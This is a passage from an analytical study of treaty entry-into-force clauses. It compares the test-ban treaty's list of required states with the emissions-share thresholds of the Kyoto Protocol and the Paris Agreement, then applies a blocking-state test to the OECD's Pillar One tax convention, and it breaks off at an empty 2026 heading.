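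On 20 June Ramaker proposed that if the listed states had not all ratified within five years, 75 ratifications from any states would be enough, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference. The conference could decide to go ahead by a two-thirds majority, and any ratifying state that disagreed could postpone its own membership until the whole list had joined. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but China, Russia, Pakistan and the United Kingdom rejected it. Six days later, at a hot and bad-tempered evening session, the Mexican moderator asked each delegation whether it could accept the clause in the May draft. Only India said no, but most delegations seem to have thought he was asking whether they had instructions to oppose it.

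Ramaker replaced the 37 states with the 44 on 28 June. At about the same time, after President Clinton discussed the matter with the British prime minister at a summit in Lyon, Weston received instructions to be more flexible. The instructions came too late to change anything. In early July the United States decided that reopening the text was riskier than accepting the clause.

### India's objection

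India objected to both the treaty and its entry-into-force clause. It argued that a test ban would preserve the nuclear powers' lead unless they also agreed to disarm by a fixed date. In January 1996 it proposed that the treaty not enter into force until all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. India knew that the five nuclear powers would never accept this, and many delegations saw the proposal as an excuse to stay out.

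Critics of the clause said it coerced India. On 20 June Ambassador Arundhati Ghose told the Conference that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its present form. She also rejected any wording that would affect India's sovereign right to decide whether to join. In July she said that if countries insisted on listing India, they "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

The complaint was legally weak, because being on the list places no obligation on a state, and Ramaker put on record that every state remained free to decide whether to sign. India feared that the conferences on speeding up ratification might lead to sanctions, so he also confirmed that they had nothing to do with UN Security Council measures. But some of the clause's supporters did intend it to pressure India. At the evening session on 26 June, Weston reportedly described India as "wriggling on the end of a hook".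 Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony. The same day, India withdrew its seismic stations from the monitoring system, which ended the technical cooperation that might have drawn it towards the treaty later.

On 8 August Ghose proposed requiring 65 ratifications from any states, and she apparently dropped the demand that entry into force depend on disarmament. She warned that India would block the text if the clause still included India. India would almost certainly not have joined the treaty under its own formula, but it seems to have been willing to let other states go ahead without it.

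### From Geneva to the General Assembly

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India was able to stop it from adopting the text in August 1996. Ramaker then tried to pass on a report of the negotiations without the treaty attached, but India blocked that too, with support from Iran.

Belgium and Australia got around this by taking the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. On 22 August, moments before the last meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador used a speech of thanks to ask the Conference to issue the treaty text as an official document, and the president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Within hours, Australia's ambassador in New York asked for a meeting of the General Assembly. Australia's resolution to adopt the treaty had 127 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of the UN's members, and India gave up its plan to propose amendments, including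 to Article XIV.

The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against. Several governments criticised the entry-into-force clause during the debate, and one speaker said it "virtually guaranteed indefinite hibernation". Adoption by the Assembly bypassed India's veto in Geneva, but the treaty still could not enter into force without India's ratification, and Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign.

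### Thirty years of ratifications

More than 70 states signed in the first week, including all five recognised nuclear powers. France and the United Kingdom deposited their ratifications together in April 1998. India and Pakistan's nuclear tests the following month were a serious setback. So was the US Senate's vote on 13 October 1999, which rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Russia deposited its ratification in 2000.

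Opponents in the Senate argued that other states could cheat undetected and that the United States might not be able to maintain its arsenal without testing. Their case did not depend on Article XIV. The chief American negotiator testified that the treaty gave the United States nearly everything it had wanted on verification. Johnson blames the defeat mostly on party conflict and on an administration that had not made its case. No president has put the treaty to a vote since. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never had the votes. Donald Trump's first administration declined to resubmit the treaty, and Joe Biden supported it without pressing the Senate.

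Indonesia ratified in 2012 and is the most recent Annex 2 state to do so. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, saying it was matching the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified.

Nine of the required states therefore have no ratification in place. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and Russia have. Signing obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The only states that have openly tested since the treaty opened for signature are the three that never signed it, but they may have stayed out because they wanted to test, so this is poor evidence that signing restrains states.

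On 7 July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty. *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a statement from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, called this a milestone for a region that had suffered from nuclear testing. It also reported that nine Annex 2 ratifications were still needed. Tonga is not an Annex 2 state, so its ratification did not reduce that number.

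The longer record shows the same thing. The 2008 figures below come from Johnson's book, and the 2012 figures come from *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), a fact sheet by the US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance.

| | All ratifications | By Annex 2 states | By other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2008 | 148 | 35 | 113 |
| April 2012 | 157 | 36 | 121 |
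| July 2026 | 179 | 35 | 144 |

In nearly eighteen years the treaty gained 31 ratifications and came no closer to entering into force.

### Did the clause cause the deadlock?

In one sense, naming the required states has kept the treaty from entering into force. The treaty would be in force if it had required only a number of ratifications, at any level proposed in Geneva. The Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* gave an early tally of 69 ratifications, more than Japan, Australia or India had asked for. Ramaker's plan of 20 June could have brought the treaty into force as early as March 2002.

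But some of the looser formulas would have failed as well. Sweden's condition included all five nuclear powers, so the treaty would still need ratification by the United States and China. The waiver conference that the United States proposed could not have helped, because it could use its power only after the five had ratified. Removing India, Israel and Pakistan, the most controversial names in Geneva, would not have brought the treaty into force if the five had stayed on the list. To avoid the deadlock, the negotiators had to be willing to let the treaty take effect without the United States, and few of them seem to have considered that in 1996.

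Whether the clause made any state refuse to join is harder to establish. India is the most likely case, since the clause turned its decision into a public test of national independence. George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia's nuclear politics, warned of this in a memo in early June 1996. However, India's new prime minister had reportedly authorised nuclear tests in May 1996, before Ramaker's first draft appeared, and lost office before they could take place. A government that close to testing would probably have stayed out under any clause. More likely, the clause led India to withhold its cooperation and its consent in Geneva, and made it somewhat harder for a later government to change its mind.

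The clause may have made Senate approval harder to win by leaving the United States without a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which required only a set number of ratifications, was about to enter into force by early 1997. The Clinton administration could tell senators that the United States would lose important posts and a say in early decisions if the convention started without it, and the Senate approved ratification just in time. The administration could not make that argument for the test ban, which could not enter into force until the United States ratified it. Still, one comparison between two very different treaties can't show that a deadline would have changed the Senate's 1999 vote.

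Pakistan is a more direct test, because the British strategy depended on it. Pakistan could have ratified in 1996 without accepting the ban before India did. It voted for the treaty in the General Assembly but then refused to sign until its regional situation allowed, which other governments took to mean until India signed. The clause was supposed to reassure Pakistan, but the legal protection it gave was not enough to make Pakistan join.

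Defenders of the clause can reply that there would have been no treaty without it. Dutch officials recalled that China and Russia had refused to work from any chairman's draft that lacked a strict clause, and Russia's ambassador later maintained that his government could not have compromised. Johnson concludes that none of the three main supporters would have walked away over a slightly less rigid clause. Her argument is convincing for the United Kingdom, because its instructions did change, and plausible for China and Russia. She notes that China's ambassador described other issues as make-or-break but never this one. For Russia, she relies on a former American official's memory of a memo from Moscow, which proposed that if the Geneva talks failed, the five nuclear powers should conclude the treaty themselves and then open it to others. Ramaker knew nothing of the memo and had reason to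 fear losing the whole treaty.

### What the treaty would be worth without them

Seven of the nine missing states have nuclear weapons. If the treaty entered into force without the nine, it would place a new legal ban on testing by the United Kingdom and France. For almost all the other members, it would repeat a promise they had already made under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The main practical gain from entry into force would be on-site inspections. The organisation in Vienna can already run its monitoring system, but it cannot inspect the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty is in force. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would then have to approve each inspection, and inspectors would have a right to enter only the territory of parties. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time*, reports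 that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. Inspections are meant to settle such accusations, but with all three countries outside the treaty, inspectors could not go to Russia or China.

The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere may have influenced a state that never joined it. The treaty needed ratification only by the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it entered into force within three months. France stayed out. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, arguing that so many states had accepted the ban that it applied to everyone, and France then stopped testing in the atmosphere. However, it moved its tests underground, which a comprehensive ban would also prohibit, and the court case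 was only one of the pressures on it.

The treaty's entry into force would also have been worth more in the early 2000s than now, because Russia would have become a party. To leave, it would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. In 2023 it had to do neither, because those rules apply only to parties. The rules would not have stopped a determined government, but they would have made leaving slower and more embarrassing.

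### Who is waiting for whom

Few of the governments whose ratification is still needed say they oppose a test ban. Most cite another state as their reason for not ratifying, or other governments assume they are waiting for one.

- China has supported the treaty since 1996 and for years explained that its legislature was still considering the matter. Johnson's impression was that it was waiting for the United States and perhaps for India.
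- Russia has tied its position to that of the United States.
- Pakistan has promised to join when India does. Johnson doubted by 2009 that this still held, because Pakistan resented the nuclear trade deal that the United States had given India.
- Egypt appears to be waiting for Israel and possibly Iran. Iran has been able to point to Israel, Egypt and the United States. Neither is likely to ratify unless it is sure of Israel.
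- Israel takes part in the Vienna organisation's work but worries about inspections at its nuclear site at Dimona. There were also reports that the administration of George W. Bush had persuaded it not to ratify.

All nine states are more likely to ratify if some would follow others. If each had an even chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all would do so is 0.5⁹, or 1 in 512. If instead China and Russia would follow the United States, Pakistan would follow India, and Egypt and Iran would follow Israel, only four decisions are left, including North Korea's, and the chance rises to 1 in 16. Even odds are generous for any of the four, but the comparison shows why supporters concentrate on a few governments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argued during Obama's first term that ratification by the United States could lead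 others to follow, and that China and India had no excuse for waiting.

Article XIV gives these states no legal reason to wait, since ratifying early would not bind them before the others had joined. Some governments may be holding back their ratification to trade for something else, as Johnson feared Pakistan would. For others, waiting may be a polite way of refusing, since a promise to follow India commits them to nothing while India shows no sign of ratifying. The states that have promised to follow others may not all keep their word. No other missing state followed when Indonesia ratified in 2012, though this is only weak evidence, since none had said it was waiting for Indonesia.

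### Signs that a name list is failing

The test-ban treaty gave several warnings, some of them before the text was final.

1. A state on the draft list says that it will not join. Ghose did so nearly three months before the General Assembly voted. Unless the other governments have something to offer that might change its mind, they should assume it means what it says and either remove the name or add a way round it.

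2. The governments that demanded the list do not ratify. China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt were the main supporters of a strict clause in June 1996, and only the British ratification is in place today. A drafter can ask such governments during the negotiations when they expect to ratify, and treat a vague answer as a reason to loosen the clause.

3. The total rises while the number of missing names stays the same. The useful figure is the time since a required state last ratified, which for this treaty is fourteen years.

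4. The missing states' reasons refer to one another. In August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026), the European Union called on the remaining states to join "without any preconditions or further delay". When two missing states each make the other's ratification a precondition, separate appeals to them are unlikely to work.

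5. A required state takes its ratification back. A declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, made more than 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, regrets both the lack of progress among the Annex 2 states and the withdrawal of one ratification. Governments that want the treaty now have to keep the other 35 from following Russia as well as persuade the missing nine.

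## Requiring a share of the problem: the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Climate negotiators also wanted to ensure that the big polluters joined, but they required ratification by states that together produced a set share of emissions instead of listing states by name. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement used nearly the same numbers, yet Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force and Paris took less than one.

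### Kyoto's formula

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. It committed industrialised countries to bring their combined greenhouse gas emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries could join without taking on targets.

Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol, in the text from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), required at least 55 parties to the 1992 UN climate convention to ratify. The industrialised countries among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day after both conditions were met.

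The negotiators fixed the emissions figures in advance by counting only what governments had reported by the day of adoption. The conference listed these figures in a UNFCCC table of 34 countries. Ukraine, a large emitter with its own target, is missing from the table, apparently because it had not reported in time. Its ratification could therefore add to the number of parties but not to the percentage.

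States could block the protocol only if together they held more than 45 per cent of the total. The United States held 36.1 per cent, so it could not do this alone. Its refusal did, however, change what the others could do:

| States already out | Share left | States without which the rest fall below 55 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None |
| United States | 63.9 | Russia (17.4) |
| United States and Australia | 61.8 | Russia, Japan (8.5), Germany (7.4) |

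In March 2001 the United States declared its opposition to the Kyoto Protocol. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report* (2001), a record of the UN climate talks, says the United States called the protocol "fatally flawed" because it would damage the American economy and exempted developing countries from full participation. Without the United States and Russia, the remaining countries held 46.5 per cent of the industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, less than the 55 per cent required. Once the United States had withdrawn its support, the protocol therefore needed Russia's ratification to enter into force, although neither Russia's share nor the treaty text had changed.

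Australia also stayed out until after the protocol entered into force, which made Japan and Germany required states as well. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, noted late in 2001 that the European Union (EU) now depended on both Russia and Japan. A required state gains leverage only if other governments believe it might stay out, and Germany's position attracted less attention because nobody expected it to refuse.

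### What Russia got for ratifying

The protocol's terms favoured Russia even before anyone depended on its ratification. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but the collapse of Soviet industry had cut them by about 30 per cent by 2000. It could expect to meet the target without effort and sell its unused allowance to other countries.

The American refusal gave Russia leverage but removed the largest likely buyer of those allowances. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom 2007) cites estimates from 2001 that sales could earn Russia $4 billion to $35 billion a year. By 2004, another estimate put the range at $150 million to $2 billion. The treaty itself was now worth less to Russia, which had more to gain than before by demanding concessions in return for ratifying it.

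Russia obtained its first concession in Marrakesh in November 2001, where governments were finishing the protocol's detailed rules. Most signatories were waiting for these rules before deciding whether to ratify. Romania, the only industrialised country that had already ratified, accounted for 1.2 per cent of the group's emissions. The rules let countries claim some credit for the carbon absorbed by their managed forests, up to limits agreed in Bonn that July. According to edie's *Russia stalls final outcome of international climate talks*, Russia threatened to block the whole agreement because it considered its limit too low.

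The conference gave way, and the draft decision, UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), set Russia's limit at 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, almost double the Bonn figure. A footnote describes the change as correcting an error. Another UNFCCC version of the draft has 25 million tonnes, so Russia may have won the last 8 million in the final hours of the talks. The new limit equalled about 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 5 per cent of Russia's 1990 emissions. Russia's emissions were already far below its target, so it did not need the credits to comply.

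Russia bargained as part of a loose alliance with Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance held out for two days after most other groups had accepted the Marrakesh package. The Indian magazine Frontline wrote that it got its way because it "held the key of ratification".

The larger prize was support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU had insisted that Russia first raise its domestic energy prices to world levels. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004) described the Kyoto Protocol as a valuable card for Russia in these talks. On 21 May the EU signed an agreement backing Russian membership. DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004) quotes President Vladimir Putin as saying that the EU had "met us halfway" and that Russia would move faster towards ratification.

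Neither government acknowledged a trade, and Putin denied a formal bargain. But Russia's envoy to the EU had said publicly that ratification would depend on other governments satisfying Russia's interests in areas such as the WTO. An economist at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, also told Henry and Sundstrom that the group had passed suggestions to the European Commission about what might persuade Russia. The link is therefore well supported, though the agreement did not bring Russia into the WTO, which it joined only in 2012.

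Bargaining probably does not explain the whole delay. Russia's prime minister announced in September 2002 that Russia would ratify, but the process then stalled. Putin's chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, predicted that the target would force Russia to choose between slower growth and buying allowances. Most economists disagreed, but some of Putin's hesitation may have been real. Henry and Sundstrom conclude that Putin also wanted Russia to look like a reliable partner of Europe, and that the WTO concession reinforced this motive.

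States whose ratification was not essential could also be offered something. *The Kyoto Protocol*, a quantitative study of how governments bargained over the treaty, found that European countries offered most participants incentives such as EU membership. Poland could not have blocked the protocol by itself, but it stood to gain EU membership. Russia's position probably let it demand more, but it might have been offered something anyway.

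UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan received Russia's ratification in Nairobi on 18 November 2004, as he announced in the United Nations' *Entry into force of Kyoto Protocol, following Russia’s ratification, historic step forward* (2004). The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. By then it had 128 parties, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, more than twice the number it required.

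The entry-into-force condition gave the most leverage to Russia, a state of which the treaty required very little. Russia's ratification made the other parties' targets binding but changed little in Russia, which could comply without cutting emissions. Russia was also the last industrialised party to submit a full emissions inventory, in early 2007.

### The Paris formula

Article 21 of the Paris Agreement sets the same thresholds as the Kyoto Protocol, 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions. However, the percentage now refers to global greenhouse gas emissions instead of the 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of the industrialized countries listed in Annex I. The delay between meeting the thresholds and entry into force was also cut from 90 days to 30.

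| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions counted | Carbon dioxide from industrialised countries in 1990 | Greenhouse gases from all countries, latest reported figures |
| Wait after the condition is met | 90 days | 30 days |
| United States | 36.1% | 17.89% |
| Russia | 17.4% | 7.53% |
| China | Not counted | 20.09% |

The figures again come from a fixed table, which the UNFCCC attached to the report of the Paris conference. It uses the emissions each government had most recently reported by 12 December 2015, the day the agreement was adopted. The figure for the United States is from 2013, for China from 2005, for India from 2000 and for Trinidad and Tobago from 1990. The table leaves out land use and forestry, which would have raised the shares of countries with heavy deforestation. Five countries, including Libya and Somalia, have no figure.

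The table poorly reflects global emissions in 2015, and according to its own note it should be used only for Article 21. China's emissions had grown a great deal since 2005, so an up-to-date table would have given China a larger share and more power to block entry into force. But the table fixed the figures before anyone signed, as the annexes to the copper and jute documents did, and this gave more certainty than a table that changed over time would have.

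Blocking the agreement again required states with more than 45 per cent of emissions to stay out, and no single state came near that share. China and the United States together accounted for 37.98 per cent. Without them, the agreement would have needed states accounting for 55 of the remaining 62.02 percentage points, or 88.7 per cent of the remaining emissions. It could still have entered into force if other states accounting for up to 7.02 points had stayed out. Russia alone accounted for 7.53, so a refusal by all three would have blocked it. A refusal by China, the United States, India and Japan would also have been enough.

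Under the Paris formula, Russia could therefore have regained the position it held under Kyoto only if the two largest emitters had first refused to join.

### From April to November 2016

The agreement opened for signature in New York on 22 April 2016, and 175 parties signed that day. Fifteen of them, mostly small island states, also deposited their ratifications. The running totals below combine the emissions table with deposit dates, most of which come from Verdragenbank.

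| Date in 2016 | Deposits | Running share of emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Fifteen states | Under 0.1% |
| 3 September | China and the United States, together | 39.1% |
| 21 September | About thirty states, including Brazil and Mexico | 47.8% |
| 2 October | India | 51.9% |
| 5 October | The EU and seven of its members, Canada, Bolivia, Nepal | 58.8% |

Epatko (2016), in *Paris climate agreement to enter into force on Nov. 4*, reported that the September deposits took the agreement past 55 parties but left it short of 55 per cent of emissions. After New Zealand's deposit on 4 October, the parties accounted for 52.1 per cent of emissions. Canada, Bolivia and Nepal together could add only 2.1 points, so the agreement could not have met the emissions condition on 5 October without the European deposits.

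The EU's own ratification added a party but no emissions. The emissions came from the seven member states that deposited their ratifications alongside it: Germany, France, Austria, Hungary, Slovakia, Malta and Portugal. Their shares totalled 4.6 per cent, well below the 12.08 per cent that the table gives for the whole EU. The thirty days ended on 4 November, three days before the annual UN climate conference opened, again in Marrakesh.

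Sources give different totals for 5 October. *Paris Agreement enters into force in record time* (2016), from the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), gives 72 countries with 56.75 per cent. *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle*, from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, gives 74 parties with 58.82 per cent. The difference of 2.07 points equals the combined shares of Canada (1.95) and Bolivia (0.12), which both deposited that day, so EDF's count evidently did not yet include them. Both totals are above the threshold and lead to the same date of entry into force.

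### Which states made the difference

Negotiators originally intended the agreement to start in 2020, and even after they settled on the 55/55 rule, few people expected it to enter into force before 2017 or 2018. The deposit dates allow a rough test of how much the early start depended on particular states, assuming that if those states had stayed out, every other state would still have ratified on the day it did.

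| Who stays out | Date the rest reach 55 per cent | Deposit that completes the total |
|---|---|---|
| All EU members | 25 October 2016 | Côte d'Ivoire |
| United States | 8 November 2016 | Japan |
| China | 10 November 2016 | Pakistan |
| United States and China | 7 October 2019 | Russia |
| United States, China and Russia | Never | – |

Given these dates, the absence of any one of the three largest emitters, counting the EU as one, would have delayed entry into force by no more than about five weeks. The absence of both China and the United States would have delayed it by three years, and Russia would have had time to ask for something in return for joining.

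The table's assumption is generous, because many governments probably joined when they did because China and the United States already had, or because they wanted to be members in time for Marrakesh. The delays shown are therefore minimums. Still, the table shows how much room the Paris formula left for states to stay out, room that Kyoto's formula lacked after March 2001.

### Why governments ratified so quickly

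An entry-into-force formula can allow a treaty to start early, but only if governments ratify it quickly. In 2016, governments had several reasons to ratify the Paris Agreement quickly that had little to do with Article 21.

Probably most important, each government had written its own target under the Paris Agreement. The agreement obliges members to report on their climate plans and renew them every five years, but they decide what the plans contain, and the emissions targets are not legally binding. Ratifying therefore committed a government to little it had not already chosen. This helps explain why rich and poor countries joined together, which differences in the percentage rule would not explain.

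Self-set targets also removed an obstacle to the United States joining. Harvey (2016), in *11 New Ratifications Trigger Paris Agreement Entry into Force*, explains that US negotiators had pushed for non-binding targets because binding ones would have needed a vote in a Republican-controlled Senate. President Obama could then join without a vote. If he had needed one, the United States would almost certainly have stayed out. By the arithmetic above, its absence alone would have caused a short delay. But China had timed its ratification to coincide with the American one and might have waited too, in which case the delay could have lasted years.

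The American election on 8 November gave supporters good reason to bring the agreement into force before a new president could take office. Donald Trump had promised to "cancel" it, and before entry into force he could simply have taken back the ratification, as Russia later did with the test-ban treaty. Once the agreement is in force for a member, that member must wait three years to give notice of withdrawal, and the notice takes another year to take effect. In the public statements that Harvey quotes, however, Obama and his secretary of state, John Kerry, talk about momentum and not the election.

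The thirty-day wait mattered because it let the Paris Agreement enter into force before Trump's inauguration. With the same deposits, the high seas agreement's 120-day wait would have moved that date to 2 February 2017, thirteen days after he took office, and the test ban's 180-day wait would have moved it to April. As it was, the United States could not leave until November 2020. This delayed only the end of its formal membership, since nothing in the agreement could make Trump's administration carry out Obama's plan.

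On 30 September the EU's environment ministers agreed that it could join before all 28 member states had finished their domestic procedures, and the European Parliament approved this on 4 October. Waiting for every member state would have taken another year, because the last to ratify, the Czech Republic, did so on 5 October 2017. Judging by the dates above, the EU's early entry brought the agreement into force only about twenty days sooner. It mattered more for the EU itself, which would otherwise have missed the first meeting of the agreement's members.

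Governments also ratified the Paris Agreement before they had agreed on its detailed rules. UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016) listed the rule book for reporting and accounting among the unfinished tasks. WRI worried that countries with slower procedures might be shut out of writing it, and suggested keeping the first meeting formally open, perhaps until 2018. Ratifying first was awkward, but it had an advantage over the order under Kyoto, when Russia could make its ratification depend on the forest rules in 2001. The Paris Agreement was already in force when governments met in Marrakesh in 2016, so no state could hold it back to get better terms.

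### What a comparison with the test ban can establish

The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, although its conditions used the same two figures as the Paris Agreement's, 55 parties and 55 percent of emissions. Kyoto's delay makes it hard to conclude, from comparing the Paris Agreement with the test-ban treaty, that percentage thresholds work and lists of required states do not.

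Under Kyoto's formula, the Paris Agreement would have met its condition for entry into force only eight days later than it did. By 5 October 2016, the industrialised countries that had joined accounted for 51.6 per cent of the emissions in Kyoto's table, and Poland and Sweden would have taken the total past 55 per cent on 13 October. The new formula therefore cannot be the main reason the agreement met its condition so quickly.

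Counting all countries' emissions cut the American share by half and Russia's by more than half, which reduced the damage that one refusal could do. If the United States had refused in 2016, Russia would again have been a required state under Kyoto's table, and it did not ratify until October 2019. Under the Paris table, the other states would have reached the threshold on 8 November 2016, assuming they deposited their ratifications on the same dates as they actually did.

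The comparison with the test ban does support the narrower conclusion that any list of required states makes a treaty wait for the least willing state on it, however small that state's part in the problem. If Article 21 had named the sixteen largest emitters in the table, the Paris Agreement would still not be in force, because Iran, the sixteenth with 1.30 per cent of emissions, has signed the agreement but never ratified it.

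The Paris Agreement is weak evidence on whether a different condition would have brought the test ban into force, because the two treaties differ in almost everything that could affect a government's willingness to join. The test ban permanently forbids something that several of its required states may want to do, while the Paris Agreement lets states set their own targets. The test ban also needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which the Paris Agreement did not. If the Paris Agreement had imposed binding cuts and needed that vote, the outcome under a share condition might have resembled Kyoto's.

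Incomplete membership also matters less for an emissions treaty than for a nuclear test ban. If countries with 58.8 per cent of emissions cut them, the atmosphere benefits even if the rest do nothing, although some of the gain may be lost as industry moves. A test ban without India gives Pakistan little reason to feel safer. A percentage threshold makes sense where the problem can be measured in amounts that add up, such as emissions or shipping tonnage, but it is hard to say what a percentage would measure for nuclear testing.

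### After the United States left

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It withdrew on 4 November 2020, deposited a new ratification on 20 January 2021 and rejoined thirty days later. It gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and Verdragenbank records its exit on 27 January 2026. The second departure took only a year because the three-year minimum had already passed.

The agreement remained in force for the other parties after each exit, because an entry-into-force condition applies only once. Article 55 of the Vienna Convention contains this rule (United Nations, 1980).

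The article covers the number of parties, not their share of emissions. Even so, the Paris Agreement would almost certainly remain in force if its members' share fell below 55 per cent. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can end only on grounds found in the treaty itself or in the convention, and neither includes a fall in the members' share. Article 21 of the agreement determines when it enters into force and does not require members to maintain any share afterwards.

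The question has not come up in practice. According to the UNFCCC, 194 of the 198 parties to the climate convention belong to the agreement. Of the other four, Iran, Libya and Yemen have signed but not ratified, and the United States has left. Based on the 2015 table, the remaining members still account for about 80.7 per cent of emissions.

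## Finding which states a formula allows to block the treaty

Anyone with Kyoto's emissions table could have worked out in 1997, before most governments had signed, that Russia would become a required state if the United States refused to ratify. The same check works on any draft condition for which the figures exist.

### Testing a draft

1. List the weight that the condition gives each state, such as its share of emissions or tonnage. In a condition that only counts ratifications, every state weighs 1. Add up the weights and subtract the threshold. What remains is the slack, the weight that the treaty can do without. Use the sum of the listed weights and not 100 per cent, because some states may have no figure, as Ukraine had none under Kyoto.

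2. Take out the largest state and see whether the rest can still meet the threshold. Put it back and try the next largest. A state is required if its weight is greater than the slack. Once a state turns out not to be required, no smaller state can be either.

3. Take out states in pairs, then in larger groups. Adding weights from the top of the list until they exceed the slack gives the size of the smallest blocking group. The likeliest group to refuse may be a different one, so try allies, members of the same bloc and governments that already have doubts. It also helps to leave out one doubtful state and repeat step 2 on the others, which is how Russia would have shown up in Kyoto's table.

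4. Do the same for every part of the condition. Some parts may be outside the main clause, for example in a later vote or in another treaty that has to enter into force first.

5. Repeat all of this with the weights that states may have in five or ten years, unless the treaty fixes them.

The test produces a list of the states and groups that could block the treaty. The list doesn't show whether they will ratify, but a drafter can use it to identify whom to ask.

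### The OECD's tax convention

In October 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosts tax negotiations among more than 140 countries, published a draft convention on taxing the largest multinational companies. It covers groups with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10 per cent of revenue. The countries where a group's customers are would be able to tax a quarter of the profit beyond that 10 per cent. In exchange, members that charge digital services taxes would give them up.

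Article 48 of the OECD's draft *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* requires 30 ratifications from states that together hold at least 600 points. An annex divides a nominal 1,000 points among countries according to their share of the parent companies of the groups covered. The listed points add up to 999, probably because of rounding. The United States has 486, China 94, Hong Kong 88 and France 56. Fourteen other countries have between 2 and 49 each, and the rest have none.

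The slack is 999 − 600, or 399 points. The United States holds 486 points, more than the slack, so it is a required state. All the other states together hold 513 points, 87 short of the 600 needed.

| Who stays out | Points left | Can the rest reach 600? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 999 | Yes |
| United States | 513 | No |
| China, with Hong Kong | 817 | Yes |
| China, with Hong Kong, and France | 761 | Yes |
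| Those two, the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany | 620 | Yes |
| Those five and Switzerland | 586 | No |

Hong Kong appears with China because it cannot ratify for itself. Its points count together with China's if China extends the convention to it.

No other state has nearly as much power to block the convention as the United States. If the United States joins, at least six other states would have to stay out to block it. Even if China and all seven European Union members on the list stayed out, the rest would still have 652 points. The requirement of 30 ratifications gives no single state a veto, since more than 110 of the countries in the talks would have to stay out to keep the total below 30. Because only 17 states have any points, the requirement does ensure that at least 13 of the 30 ratifications come from states that have none.

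Lowering the threshold would not have helped much. At 500 points the United States would no longer be required, but if it refused, the other states would have only 13 points more than they needed. Each of the ten states with more than 13 points, including Ireland, India and Spain, would then be required. For the treaty to enter into force if both the United States and China with Hong Kong refused, the threshold could be no higher than 331 points. When one state holds almost half the points, a share condition depends on that state unless the threshold is very low.

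The dependence was probably intended. The convention lets new countries tax a company's profits, so the countries that already tax those profits must give relief, or the company pays tax on them twice. Under Article 48, the ratifying states must consider how many of the countries that would owe this relief have joined. Bringing the convention into force without the country where nearly half the companies have their headquarters would have made little sense.

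### A second vote and a way for the convention to end

Once the condition is met, the states that have ratified must still hold a meeting under Article 48 to decide "whether and on what date" the convention enters into force. The decision needs a simple majority of those states, and the states in favour must again hold 600 points.

This vote creates new blocking groups. Suppose the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Belgium ratify along with 26 states that have no points. Together they hold exactly 600 points, so Belgium could block the convention at the meeting with its 9 points. Fifteen of the states without points could also block it, because a majority of 30 is 16. If the vote fails, the OECD's Secretary-General, as depositary, must invite the states to meet again every six months, or less often if they prefer, but the threshold never drops.

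The draft also has a lapse clause, which most treaties lack. The convention ends if a withdrawal leaves the remaining members with fewer than 550 points. Without the United States they would have at most 513, so an American withdrawal would end it for everyone. A member could withdraw only after the first five years, a restriction India has objected to.

The annex fixes the points used for entry into force. Members are supposed to update them afterwards, and the new figures would apply to the lapse clause. If the points totaled 1,000, the convention could survive an American exit only if the American share had fallen to 450 or fewer and nearly every other state with points had joined. Members normally decide by consensus, so the United States might be able to delay an update that weakened its position.

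### Where the tax convention stands in 2026

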